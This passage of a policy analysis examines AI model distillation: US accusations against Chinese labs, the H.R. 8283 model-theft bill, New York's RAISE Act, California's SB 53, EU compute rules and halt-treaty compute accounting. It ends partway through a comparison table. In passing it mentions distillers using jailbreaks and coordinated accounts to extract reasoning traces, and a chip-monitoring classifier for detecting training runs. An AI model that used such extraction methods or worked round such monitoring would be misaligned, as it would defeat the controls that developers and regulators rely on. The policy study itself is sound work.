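The agencies also say in the advisory that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September, both after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but as written, the list is poor evidence about the original R1.

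Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI and writes the newsletter Interconnects, estimates that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or about 9,400 to 25,000 tokens each. CNAS cites his estimate and compares it with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. It says the extracted data would be orders of magnitude larger, even when divided among three companies.

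If the three companies had split the exchanges equally, each share would be 8 to 21 times as large as R1's fine-tuning data, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The real shares were very unequal. At Lambert's rate, MiniMax's exchanges come to roughly 120 to 325 billion tokens, but DeepSeek's come to only 1.4 to 3.8 billion, less than R1's fine-tuning data.

In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, an analysis for LawAI, Sokhansanj (2026) points out that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax did, yet makes some of China's most powerful models. DeepSeek's distillation may have been closer to what Musk says every AI company does. Sokhansanj therefore doubts that anyone yet knows whether distillation meaningfully advances models near the frontier or mostly helps smaller ones.

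The argument is incomplete because the 150,000 exchanges are only those Anthropic detected on its own service, and OpenAI had complained about DeepSeek separately. A modest amount of good data can also have a large effect, as it did when DeepSeek trained its own student models on 800,000 examples. But 150,000 exchanges is a small number for grading. When DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning alone, the model produced over five million answers. If Claude had graded one answer per exchange, it would have graded about 3% of them.

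Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, and this is still the most useful guide to the size of the effect. If a follower has a tenth of a leader's compute and distillation reduces what it needs by a factor of 3 to 5, it still has to make up a factor of 2 to 3.3, perhaps by using better algorithms or accepting a weaker model.

Distillation's contribution is still large, at about 7 to 11 months of progress. Open-weight models recently trailed the best closed models by about four months. On these figures, they would trail by 11 to 15 months without distillation.

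Helen Toner told the Senate that the major American companies routinely distil their own best models, so the technique almost certainly works. But those companies can train on the teacher's output probabilities, while an outsider normally gets only text. The success of a model like Gemini Flash therefore doesn't show how much Moonshot could have learned from Claude.

K3's abilities may also have come from other sources. In the post accusing Moonshot of distillation, Kratsios also said the company had trained its models on GB300 servers, which contain advanced Nvidia chips. Fable had only recently been released, so Moonshot could probably have used its outputs only late in K3's training. Those outputs may have considerably improved K3's coding, for example, without supplying most of its knowledge.

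Both governments have reasons to overstate their case. Anthropic also supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and it argues that, because of distillation, Chinese progress doesn't prove those restrictions useless. On the public evidence, distillation probably saved the Chinese companies months of work and a good deal of compute. The agencies' stronger claim may be right about where the companies put their effort, but nobody has shown that it correctly identifies the source of their models' abilities.

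### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The cleanest way to measure the effect of distilled data would be to train the same model twice, once with the data and once without. CNAS points out that outside analysts have neither the Chinese companies' base models nor their training data. The distilled data are also spread across several American providers. Even with the models and all the data, a test on a frontier model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS recommends smaller experiments, which are affordable, but their results may not carry over to the largest models.

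Benchmark scores alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract reasoning puzzles. Distillation could produce this pattern, since technical skills may be easier to extract, but a decision to focus limited resources on the skills customers pay for could also produce it.

Dates would help. MiniMax's campaign concentrated on coding and tool use, and Anthropic knows when it took place. An analyst could compare the MiniMax models from before and after it, and estimate the effect as

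(gain in targeted skills) − (gain in other skills).

Suppose the score for coding rose from 50 to 65 and the score for translation rose from 50 to 58. Coding's extra 7 points would be a rough estimate of what distillation added. The estimate would probably be too high, because a company that distils coding data is likely to put more of its own effort into coding too. Comparing the result with a company that worked on coding without distilling would correct some of this, as would studying a campaign that a provider cut off halfway through.

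The companies' training records would be even better evidence, and intelligence agencies may have some of them. The bill in Congress would require a government assessment, and Just Security considers it particularly important that the assessment establish the role of distillation in each company's development.

Sokhansanj proposes that CAISI run a study that bears more directly on risk. It would test whether distillation materially improves dangerous abilities, whether it preserves or removes safeguards, and whether existing open-weight models already give the same help. A finding that distillation contributed half of a Chinese model's coding score would matter a great deal to trade policy, but much less to safety if anyone could already download an equally capable model.

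### A line drawn by permission

The objection in this dispute is to distillation without permission, and nobody proposes to stop distillation altogether. When he accused Moonshot, Kratsios said that legitimate distillation into smaller and more efficient models plays a "vital role" in open innovation. The agencies also call distillation a legitimate and useful technique.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, makes the same distinction in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under an open model's permissive licence. Adversarial distillation often involves covert access and breaks the developer's terms of use. The Forum is concerned that this kind of distillation copies a model's abilities without its safety measures.

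Adversarial distillation uses the same techniques as legitimate distillation. The Forum admits that each of the methods it lists has benign uses, which makes adversarial distillation hard to detect. One method trains a discriminator to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. Ye, Dong and colleagues used it in openly published research, with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher.

CNAS counts distillation as adversarial only if the access is unauthorised and the resulting model is for a foreign adversary or an entity under that adversary's jurisdiction or direction.

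Congress's main proposal is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model", where the querying does at least one of three things:

- it gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
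- it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- it breaks terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to train or improve another model.

Training that follows the owner's terms, or that the owner expressly authorises, is not an attack. The government may infer the purpose of the queries from circumstances such as their volume, their focus on particular abilities, and their timing relative to another model's development.

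Proposals to ban AIs from improving other AIs also use the verb "improve", but this bill applies it only where permission is missing. The bill covers American-owned closed models and penalizes only foreign persons and entities.

| Case | Extraction attack? | Penalties possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Google trains Gemini Flash on its own Pro model | No | No |
| A French company distils R1 from the published weights | No | No |
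| An American company distils a rival's closed model against its terms | Yes | No |
| A French company does the same | Yes | Yes |
| A Chinese company does the same | Yes | Yes |

No column in this table would change if the student became better at designing weapons.

The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the attackers and require it to publish a list of them. A committee would then vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their American assets. Under the June version, the vote would cover only attacks after the first assessment, so a company could avoid listing by stopping before then. The asset freeze is optional, and Just Security approves of this discretion because it leaves room to bargain with the Chinese companies.

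Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the bill on 15 April. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. In June Huizenga offered the text as an addition to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). In October members of both parties put forward a milder bill, which Johnson (2026) describes as providing guidance for companies in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Huizenga and Moolenaar's bill was evidently still not law on 15 November, when Hansen (2026) urged the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

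The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill in general but considers its definition of extraction too broad, because the definition relies heavily on violations of terms of service. A company writes its own terms and can change them at any time. If OpenAI added a clause against training any model on its outputs, a foreign university that repeated the Alpaca method could count as an attacker under the third test, even if it used its real name and paid its bills. The first two tests require some deception or circumvention, but the first also mentions "contractual" controls, which could include ordinary terms of service.

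### Is unauthorised distillation theft?

The bill's title describes distillation as theft. Sokhansanj reviews the relevant American law and concludes that this description is mostly wrong, because a distiller doesn't take the model's weights or code.

Copyright protects the program, which distillation doesn't copy, and protects a model's outputs only where a human author has contributed enough to them. Patents are also poorly suited to stopping distillation, because copying a model's answers doesn't by itself reproduce a patented method, and the laboratories haven't claimed that it does.

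Trade secret law is a closer fit. A laboratory keeps much about its models secret, but anyone with an account can see the models' answers. The laboratories' best argument is that coordinated accounts and jailbreaks let a distiller learn more than an ordinary customer could. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a federal appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over the mass collection of insurance quotes that were individually public, but that case concerned a proprietary database and also involved allegations of copied code.

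Sokhansanj says the analysis would change if distillers obtained private information such as full hidden reasoning or token probabilities. In July he saw no evidence that they had. Anthropic had already reported that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, and in September the agencies listed the extraction of reasoning among the companies' methods. A reconstructed trace may differ from the hidden original, and a laboratory's trade secret claim would be much stronger if it could prove that a distiller obtained the original.

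The most promising law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Breaking a website's terms generally does not violate the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that liability depends on whether users may enter the relevant part of the system at all, not on their purpose. But a distiller who returns under a false identity after the provider has cut it off may well violate the Act. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used others' credentials to get protected records from a public state website.

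The first two tests in H.R. 8283 mostly describe conduct that this Act may already cover, while the third would penalise foreign companies for the kind of breach that *Van Buren* generally excludes. The Center for Data Innovation thinks existing laws are probably too weak against campaigns on this scale. That is a fair reason for new powers against fraudulent access, but a weaker one for treating every breach of a training clause as a matter of national security.

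Sokhansanj opposes any new property right in model outputs, because the laboratories trained their own models on other people's writing and such a right would let them stop others from learning from their models' outputs. He would rather help companies share information and identify fraudulent accounts.

### Permission and risk

Suppose a company trains a student model on 100,000 answers from another company's model, and the other company then agrees to license the data. The license changes the student's legal status but not its parameters, so if the student could write malicious software before, it still can.

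Anthropic says illicit copies are unlikely to retain the teacher's safeguards. That is often true, but authorised distillation can also weaken them. DeepSeek distilled its own model into its 70B student, which is authorised distillation by the Forum's definition, and the student became less safe than the Llama model it started from.

A model's owner can set conditions when it permits distillation, such as safety tests before release. CNAS notes that OpenAI already offers distillation tools to business customers, and a provider could attach such conditions to them. But companies write their terms partly to protect their business. OpenAI's ban on using outputs to develop competing models would stop a harmless competitor but not a customer with permission who built a more dangerous model that didn't compete with OpenAI.

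Permission is equally unreliable as a guide to whether the frontier will move. CNAS describes how a distilled model can be a better starting point for reinforcement learning. In the method that DeepSeek used for R1, a model writes 16 answers to each question and learns nothing if all of them are wrong. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of solving each hard problem, and distillation raises this to 5%. The share of these problems from which it can learn rises from

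1 − 0.995^16 ≈ 8% to 1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 56%.

The teacher only has to provide the first improvement. After that, the student learns from its own successes, and the method doesn't limit it to the teacher's level. The company also saves its own chips for this second stage, because the teacher ran on American servers. Surpassing the teacher hardly matters for a letter-sorting model, but Moonshot ranked K3 behind only two named models, so one successful round of further training could in principle take it past them.

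According to CNAS, MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model was the first to assist in its own training. If MiniMax distilled Claude without permission, H.R. 8283 would cover the distillation but not M2.7's later work on its own training. A ban on AIs improving AIs could cover that work, but if it exempted distillation, it would not cover the copying that may have made M2.7 good enough to help.

A legislature could combine the two by exempting only authorised distillation. This would deny the exemption to a company in Moonshot's alleged position, if the law could reach it. It would still exempt the laboratory with the best model in the world, which needs nobody's permission to distil that model, has access to all its output probabilities, and is the most likely to use the result to advance the frontier.

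Requiring permission would still help enforcement. To decide whether a student model adds no new ability, a regulator has to know which teacher model it came from and test both. A licensed developer can name the teacher, and the teacher's owner can confirm this and provide access, whereas a developer that copied in secret has a strong reason to hide where its training data came from.

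## New York's RAISE Act: a law that named distillation and then dropped it

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, it put some distilled models in the same legal category as the frontier models they came from, whether or not the distillation was permitted. An amendment she signed in March 2026 removed them from that category. The December version required large developers to write safety plans, report incidents and hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Although the Act isn't a ban, its drafters had to decide whether a cheap copy of a dangerous model needs the same attention as the original, and exempting distillation from a ban raises the same question.

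### The definition that Hochul signed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) classified a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, or if it was produced by "knowledge distillation" from a model above those thresholds at a computing cost of more than $5 million. The bill defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model or its output to train "a smaller artificial intelligence model with similar or equivalent capabilities".

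Supervised learning is training on examples that come with the desired answer. DistilBERT, Alpaca and DeepSeek's student models all fit that description. On-policy distillation doesn't fit it well, because the teacher's scores act much like rewards in reinforcement learning. A laboratory that used only this method could have argued that the law didn't cover its student model.

The law covered distillation only from a larger teacher to a smaller student, which left out merged models like Solar Open 2 and large models that learn from small ones. New York therefore regulated the ordinary compression that defenders of an exemption consider harmless, but not the kinds of distillation they would be least willing to exempt. This makes some sense because a merged model at the frontier would usually pass the threshold of 10^26 operations anyway, while a small copy would escape regulation unless the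 law named it.

"Similar or equivalent capabilities" is the weakest part, since the bill sets no test or percentage for it. DeepSeek's 32B student scored 91% as high as R1 on AIME, but its 70B student scored only 40% as high as R1 on the same kind of problems in 55 languages. Lawyers could use these figures to argue either side. Read literally, the phrase would also exclude a student that was far better than its teacher. Overall similarity is also a poor guide to the harm the Act was about, which was an event that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or does $1 billion of damage. A student that lost most of its teacher's languages would be just as dangerous if it kept all of its teacher's skill with pathogens.

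A model distilled from another distilled model also didn't count, because the teacher had to qualify through its own training. Suppose a laboratory spent $20 million distilling its frontier model into model A, then $6 million distilling A into model B. A would have been covered, but B would not, even if it was nearly as capable, unless a court decided that B was indirectly a copy of the frontier model.

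### What the $5 million floor left out

The bill counted only the cost of computing for a model's final training run, at market prices for cloud computing. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, as the pairing of the two thresholds suggests, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 operations.

Five million dollars pays for a great deal of distillation. DeepSeek trained its 32B student on 4.3 billion tokens, for at most three passes. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, that took at most about 2.5 × 10^21 operations, which would cost about $2,500. The $5 million floor is 2,000 times higher. Even if R1 had counted as a frontier model, none of its students would have come near the floor. It would mainly have covered students that a developer trains from scratch on trillions of tokens.

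It is unclear whether the cost of running the teacher counts. The teacher's work probably isn't part of the student's final training run if the teacher writes its answers beforehand, but it arguably is if the teacher computes soft targets while the student trains. In the earlier example of a student with 1 billion parameters, running the teacher took more than three times as much computation as training the student. At the same ratio, counting the teacher would raise the cost of a $2 million training run to $8.7 million, and the law would cover the student.

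A floor set in dollars also allows more computation as chips improve. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, a student model that costs $10 million to train today will cost $5 million to train in about 21 months, and an identical student trained after that will fall outside the definition.

An earlier print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) set no minimum training cost for student models. The $5 million threshold was instead part of the definition of a large developer, so a company that qualified through its biggest model would have needed a safety plan for every similar student, even one that cost $100 to train. Moving the threshold to students spared those companies a lot of paperwork, but it also left out dangerous students that cost less than that to train.

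### The amendment

Before Hochul signed the December version, she and the legislature had agreed on changes to it. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (A. 9449) repeals and replaces the whole article. A frontier model is now a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the $100 million test and the distillation clause are gone.

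No specific reason for dropping distillation has turned up. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* quotes Hochul's signing memo, which mentions safety frameworks, incident reports and a new office to receive them, but not distillation. The amendment's findings about transparency and reporting don't mention it either. Cooley, a law firm, attributes most of the changes to alignment with California. The most likely explanation is that New York copied California's definition, which had no distillation clause.

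The December version was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after it became law. Hochul didn't sign the amendment, which moved that date to 1 January 2027, until 27 March, so the distillation clause may have been in force on paper for eight days.

Two other provisions relevant to distillation disappeared with it. One would have required developers to explain how they tested whether a frontier model could be used to create another, including a distilled student, in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. The other would have required them to report unauthorised use of a frontier model within 72 hours if it was evidence of such a risk. A campaign like the ones Anthropic described might have been reportable under that provision. The amended law requires developers to report unauthorised access only if it involves a model's weights and someone dies or is injured, so copying a model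 through its ordinary answers isn't reportable on that ground.

### Four students under both versions

| Student | December 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT-style copy of a frontier model, made by its owner for $1 million | Not covered, because it cost too little | Probably covered, because it starts from the teacher's parameters |
| $600 imitation of a frontier model | Not covered | Not covered |
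| $10 million student of a frontier model, trained from scratch by the teacher's owner | Covered if its capabilities are similar | Not covered |
| The same student, made by a start-up | A frontier model if its capabilities are similar, but the start-up has no duties | Not covered |

Neither version of the law would have come close to covering the real DistilBERT, because BERT was far too small. The first row is a hypothetical case in which a company copies half the layers of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and then retrains them. It is the only one of the four cases that the amendment seems to bring under the law, probably unintentionally.

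Only about $100 of Alpaca's $600 cost went on training, one fifty-thousandth of the $5 million floor, so nobody would have needed to decide whether its capabilities were similar to its teacher's.

For the $10 million student, the December version depended heavily on who had made it. Duties fell only on large developers, which had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The teacher's owner had passed that mark with the teacher alone. A start-up would have had to make more than ten such students first. But if the owner sold its student outright, with all the rights, the buyer took over the duties. A start-up could therefore have had obligations for a student it bought and none for an identical one it made. (H.R. 8283, the federal bill against unauthorised distillation, has nearly the opposite priorities, since it leaves owners alone and penalises foreign copiers.)

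Under the amended version, neither maker has duties for this student, because $10 million buys only about 10^25 operations, too few for the duties to apply. The teacher's owner must still assess the risks of using the teacher internally and send the state a summary, normally every three months. If the owner keeps the teacher private and sells the student, the state may receive no information about the student, even though it is the model the public can use.

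A serious incident might not change that. The amended law defines catastrophic risk in terms of harm from an incident "involving a frontier model", such as a frontier model giving expert help with a biological weapon. If a small student model gave the same help, the definition wouldn't apply.

The state could fill part of this gap without a new statute. The amendment lets the new office within the Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting requirements. From 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the law. The office could ask large developers to list the student models they distill from covered models. This would be little work for the companies and would give the office some evidence on whether to bring the distillation clause back.

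### Fine-tuned and from-scratch students in California

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its definition, as reproduced by the legal reference site Counsel Stack, sets the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and Cooley calls New York's version a nearly word-for-word copy. Both states count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change to "a preceding foundation model".

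The result depends on what the student was before distillation. Suppose the teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations to train:

| How the developer makes the student | Operations that count | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Trains random parameters on the teacher's outputs, using 10^25 operations | 10^25 | No |
| Fine-tunes a model that took 5 × 10^24 operations, using 10^22 more | 5.01 × 10^24 | No |
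| Retrains half of the teacher's own layers, using 10^24 operations | 3.01 × 10^26 | Probably |

A student trained from scratch has no preceding model, and the teacher's training isn't the student's "original training run", so the teacher's 3 × 10^26 operations don't count toward the student's total, though some other rules do add them. The first student may well be the most capable of the three. The count depends only on where a student's parameters came from, even if its abilities came from the teacher.

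Ordinary fine-tuning can bring a model under the law even without a teacher model. If a base model took 9.9 × 10^25 operations to train and its developer adds 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, the total passes the threshold. The law firm Cooley warns companies that fine-tuning can have this effect.

The law is less clear when someone else did the original training. A frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A start-up that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it for $1,000 hasn't itself used that much, so on a plain reading it has no duties, though the model it produces is still a frontier model. Cooley advises companies that modify such models to check whether the law applies to them, so it evidently doesn't regard the matter as settled.

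These rules in effect exempt most distillation, with none of the conditions that defenders of an exemption might accept, such as showing that the student is weaker than its teacher or testing the student's safeguards. That may be tolerable in a transparency law, but a ban that used the same definition would let a laboratory train a dangerous student as long as it started from a small enough model.

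### Two federal bills that don't mention distillation

A bill that doesn't mention distillation may or may not cover it, depending on how the bill is written. ControlAI's ban on AIs improving AIs covers distillation unless someone writes an exemption, but a compute threshold misses most distilled models unless someone adds them, as New York did. Two bills from 2026 show other possibilities.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their plan, defines it as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities matching or exceeding human ones across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary doesn't mention distillation, but a student with those abilities would be illegal whatever its size or origin. The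 phrase "can easily be modified" also matters, because a student that falls just short of the definition may need only some cheap reinforcement learning to meet it, and DeepCoder-14B shows that other developers will readily do that training.

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department is staffed and has written its rules. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that "advanced" means 10^25 or more training operations. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, the $10 million student exactly meets that threshold. If only the student's own training counts, a laboratory could spend the whole pause distilling its existing models into $5 million students. The pause would then do nothing to slow diffusion, though someone who thinks distillation adds nothing to the frontier would accept that.

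Another part of the bill could still stop some of those students. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. The weapons criterion would suit distilled copies well, because it depends on what a model can do. The deception criterion looks far too broad. DeepSeek's 70B student could already write phishing messages, and hardly anyone would call it a precursor of superintelligence. A teacher that trains a separate student does not modify itself, although a model acting as its own teacher might meet the self-modification criterion. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign, which would make for a much weaker rule than a ban.

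The penalties include up to 20 years in prison, so much would depend on which reading a court chose. But the bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

Whitesides and Harrigan's U.S. House bill, the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), would set a condition on the agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology tests frontier systems before release. The institute's director could sign an agreement only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how far AI was used "to facilitate or conduct research on or development of" the system. The bill would not prohibit any form of AI development.

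A teacher model that generates a student's training data surely facilitates the student's development, so distillation fits that wording. But the duty applies only to systems that the director considers frontier systems. A compressed copy may not qualify, though a new flagship model distilled from a dozen specialist models almost certainly would. If the concern is capability growth, this bill is therefore better targeted than New York's definition.

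Its weakness is that it depends on what the director and the developer choose to do. The director has to think to ask about distillation. The developer can answer with any figures it already keeps in the ordinary course of business, and a company that counts lines of code written by AI may have no figure for tokens of training data written by AI. A developer can also avoid the questions entirely by not signing an agreement.

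## Halt proposals: does a copy inherit its teacher's training compute?

Even if a halt proposal that caps training compute doesn't mention distillation, someone has to decide which computations count toward a student model's total. California and New York count all the compute that went into the student's own parameters, but not the compute used to train its teacher. Two 2025 plans for stopping the race to superintelligence differ on whether the teacher's compute should count.

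Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, would count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. He sets out his rules in the *Appendixes* to his essay *Keep the Future Human*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that limits each training run separately. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to forbid superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely.

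### The computations behind one student

For example, a student with 32 billion parameters might start from another company's open-weight model and train twice on 4 billion tokens of R1's answers, which is close to what DeepSeek did with its largest Qwen student. By the usual approximations, training takes six operations per parameter per token and running a model takes two. This counts only the parameters in use for each token, as *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation* (2026) also does. R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time.

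| Computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student on 8 billion tokens | 6 × 32 × 10^9 × 8 × 10^9 ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 |
| Running R1 to write the 4 billion tokens | 2 × 37 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^9 ≈ 3 × 10^20 |
| Pretraining the student's base model, assuming 18 trillion tokens | 6 × 32 × 10^9 × 18 × 10^12 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Training R1, as Scher and colleagues report it | about 4 × 10^24 |

The last two computations are each more than 2,000 times as large as the fine-tuning, so the training compute attributed to the copy depends almost entirely on whether a rule counts the base model, the teacher, both or neither.

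### Aguirre's count

Aguirre counts every earlier computation that could have changed a given output of the model, a set he calls the compute causal graph. It includes the student's training and the preparation of its data. If another model wrote that data, it also includes everything that went into that model, and so on backwards. If it is unclear whether one computation depended on another, the person counting must assume that it did. Aguirre explicitly says that a distilled model's total includes the training of the larger model that supplied its data. For the student above, the total is about 7.5 × 10^24.

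A model doesn't inherit compute through an input that a person has significantly changed. If a chemist asks R1 for a summary and publishes it, a model that trains on her article inherits R1's compute if she left the answer unchanged, but not if she rewrote it from her own knowledge. In ordinary distillation, people choose the prompts and design the filters, but the teacher's answers go into the training set unchanged, so this exception doesn't apply to the student.

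Aguirre doesn't define "significant", and a company could try to avoid having the teacher's compute counted by paying people to edit its answers. This might be feasible for Alpaca's 52,000 short answers, since one person spending a minute on each would finish in about five months. It would be very expensive for DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, which contain roughly 3.2 billion words. Just reading them at 240 words a minute would take 110 person-years.

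Because the graph is a set, each computation counts only once. For example, if a developer makes twelve specialists from one base model and distils them into a single student, the student's total includes the base model's pretraining once, plus the twelve rounds of specialist training.

Aguirre's limit is 10^27 FLOP, so the example student uses less than 1% of it. His plan also limits how fast anyone may run a model, to 10^20 operations per second. This second limit depends on current computing speed, not past training, so a student that needs a tenth of its teacher's computation per token can produce ten times as much text under it. Counting the inherited total would therefore not address a worry about large numbers of cheap agents.

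### MIRI's count

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, and set three thresholds for it:

- above 10^24 FLOP, countries must prohibit the run;
- above 10^23, they must prohibit it if it is post-training, meaning further training of an existing model;
- above 10^22, the developer must hand over its code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing.

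Post-training includes any training of a model that existed before the treaty, so the 10^23 limit applies to the example student. Its fine-tuning took only 1.5 × 10^21, about 15% of the 10^22 that would trigger inspection. The chips would probably escape notice too, because the treaty lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside the monitored sites. Such a cluster needs 7.3 days to reach 10^22, by Scher and colleagues' figures, so it could train this student in just over a day.

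R1's part of the work isn't a training run, because its parameters don't change while it writes. The treaty is meant to let people go on using existing models, and a teacher producing training data looks much like a model answering customers. MIRI researchers have built a classifier that detects training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers. The classifier could detect the student's fine-tuning if someone were monitoring the chips used for it, but it would presumably class the teacher's work as harmless.

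Neither the treaty's articles nor the notes on them mention distillation. For a compressed copy, this omission fits the treaty's purpose reasonably well. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP already existed by mid-2025, and they accept that people will keep using these models, since many of the weights are public. In a post explaining the thresholds, MIRI says its main aim is to make sure nobody trains a superintelligence, and it recommends staying below today's frontier as a precaution, which a weaker copy of an existing model does.

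A student trained from scratch is a harder case. The 10^24 FLOP limit would let a developer train a randomly initialized model with 32 billion parameters on 5.2 trillion tokens, all of which could have been written or scored by the best model made before the treaty. Training that teacher might have taken 10^26 FLOP or more. MIRI admits it is gambling that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence, given the algorithms and data quality available when the treaty starts. But a strong teacher can keep producing better data after that, even without new algorithms.

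Inspectors would at least see a run of this size. Runs above 10^22 may use only techniques on an approved list, which MIRI expects to contain methods that predate the treaty. Ordinary distillation would presumably qualify, though the treaty's technical body could leave it off the list. Leaving it off would effectively ban large-scale distillation, but it wouldn't affect a student like the one in the example.

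### Two rules in between

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which compute counts toward that total. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a developer must count the original training of any weights it starts from. It must also count the compute used to generate training data with a model, including discarded outputs, unless the data is public. But it need not count the training of "parent model(s) used in distillation".

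For the example student, the total is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly all of it from training the base model. This total excludes the compute used to train R1. Even if R1 wrote ten answers for each one that DeepSeek kept, generating them would add only 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

In one scenario, Busbridge and colleagues counted compute the same way, including the compute used to run the teacher but not the compute used to train it. They found that the most efficient teacher is then an overtrained one, meaning a fairly small model trained for unusually long. A larger teacher uses more compute each time it runs, while extra training adds nothing to the count. The European rule would give a developer close to the threshold the same incentive to use an overtrained teacher, at least when distilling on trillions of tokens.

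The rule leaves less of a gap than it would in New York, because the European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, which could bring a small student with dangerous abilities under the law. However, somebody who fine-tunes another company's model may not count as its provider. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, they become the provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the example, a third is about 1.2 × 10^24, some 750 times what the fine-tuning took.

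Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would generally count the teacher's training compute. Their first principle is that developers should include everything they spend on a project, such as training a teacher. Otherwise companies will move as much work as they can into whatever the rules leave out. They point to DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek said cost less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of R1, although DeepSeek had used R1's outputs to improve V3.

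DeepSeek built the published R1 on V3's base model, so adding R1's total training compute to V3's would count the same pretraining twice. Aguirre's set avoids this double counting.

The second principle of Casper and colleagues is an exception for open resources that a developer gets from others for free. Their reasons are that nobody can reliably find out what went into a downloaded model, and that a model anyone can download is already part of what everyone can do. The same teacher therefore counts differently depending on how the developer got it:

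- If the developer trained the teacher itself, the teacher's training counts.
- If it bought access to a closed teacher, the queries count, with an estimate where the seller doesn't disclose the compute. The seller's own training presumably doesn't.
- If it downloaded someone else's open-weight teacher, only the computation for running it counts.

DeepSeek would have to count R1's training compute toward each of its own students, for a total of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Another company that downloaded R1 and trained an identical student would count about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP.

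That is a large difference for two identical models, but it makes some sense. The case for exempting distillation relies on the teacher already existing. Casper and colleagues also require the teacher to be available to everyone, so a laboratory that distils a secret internal model and sells the student would have to count all of the secret model's training compute.

Casper and colleagues also suggest closing a loophole in which a developer publishes its own teacher just before distilling it. A regulator could still count anything the same developer had released within, say, the previous six months. But a company could avoid this by waiting seven months, and the rule would then have encouraged it to publish the weights of its large model, which opponents of diffusion don't want.

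Here is the example student under each rule. Casper and colleagues propose no limit of their own.

| Rule | FLOP counted | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
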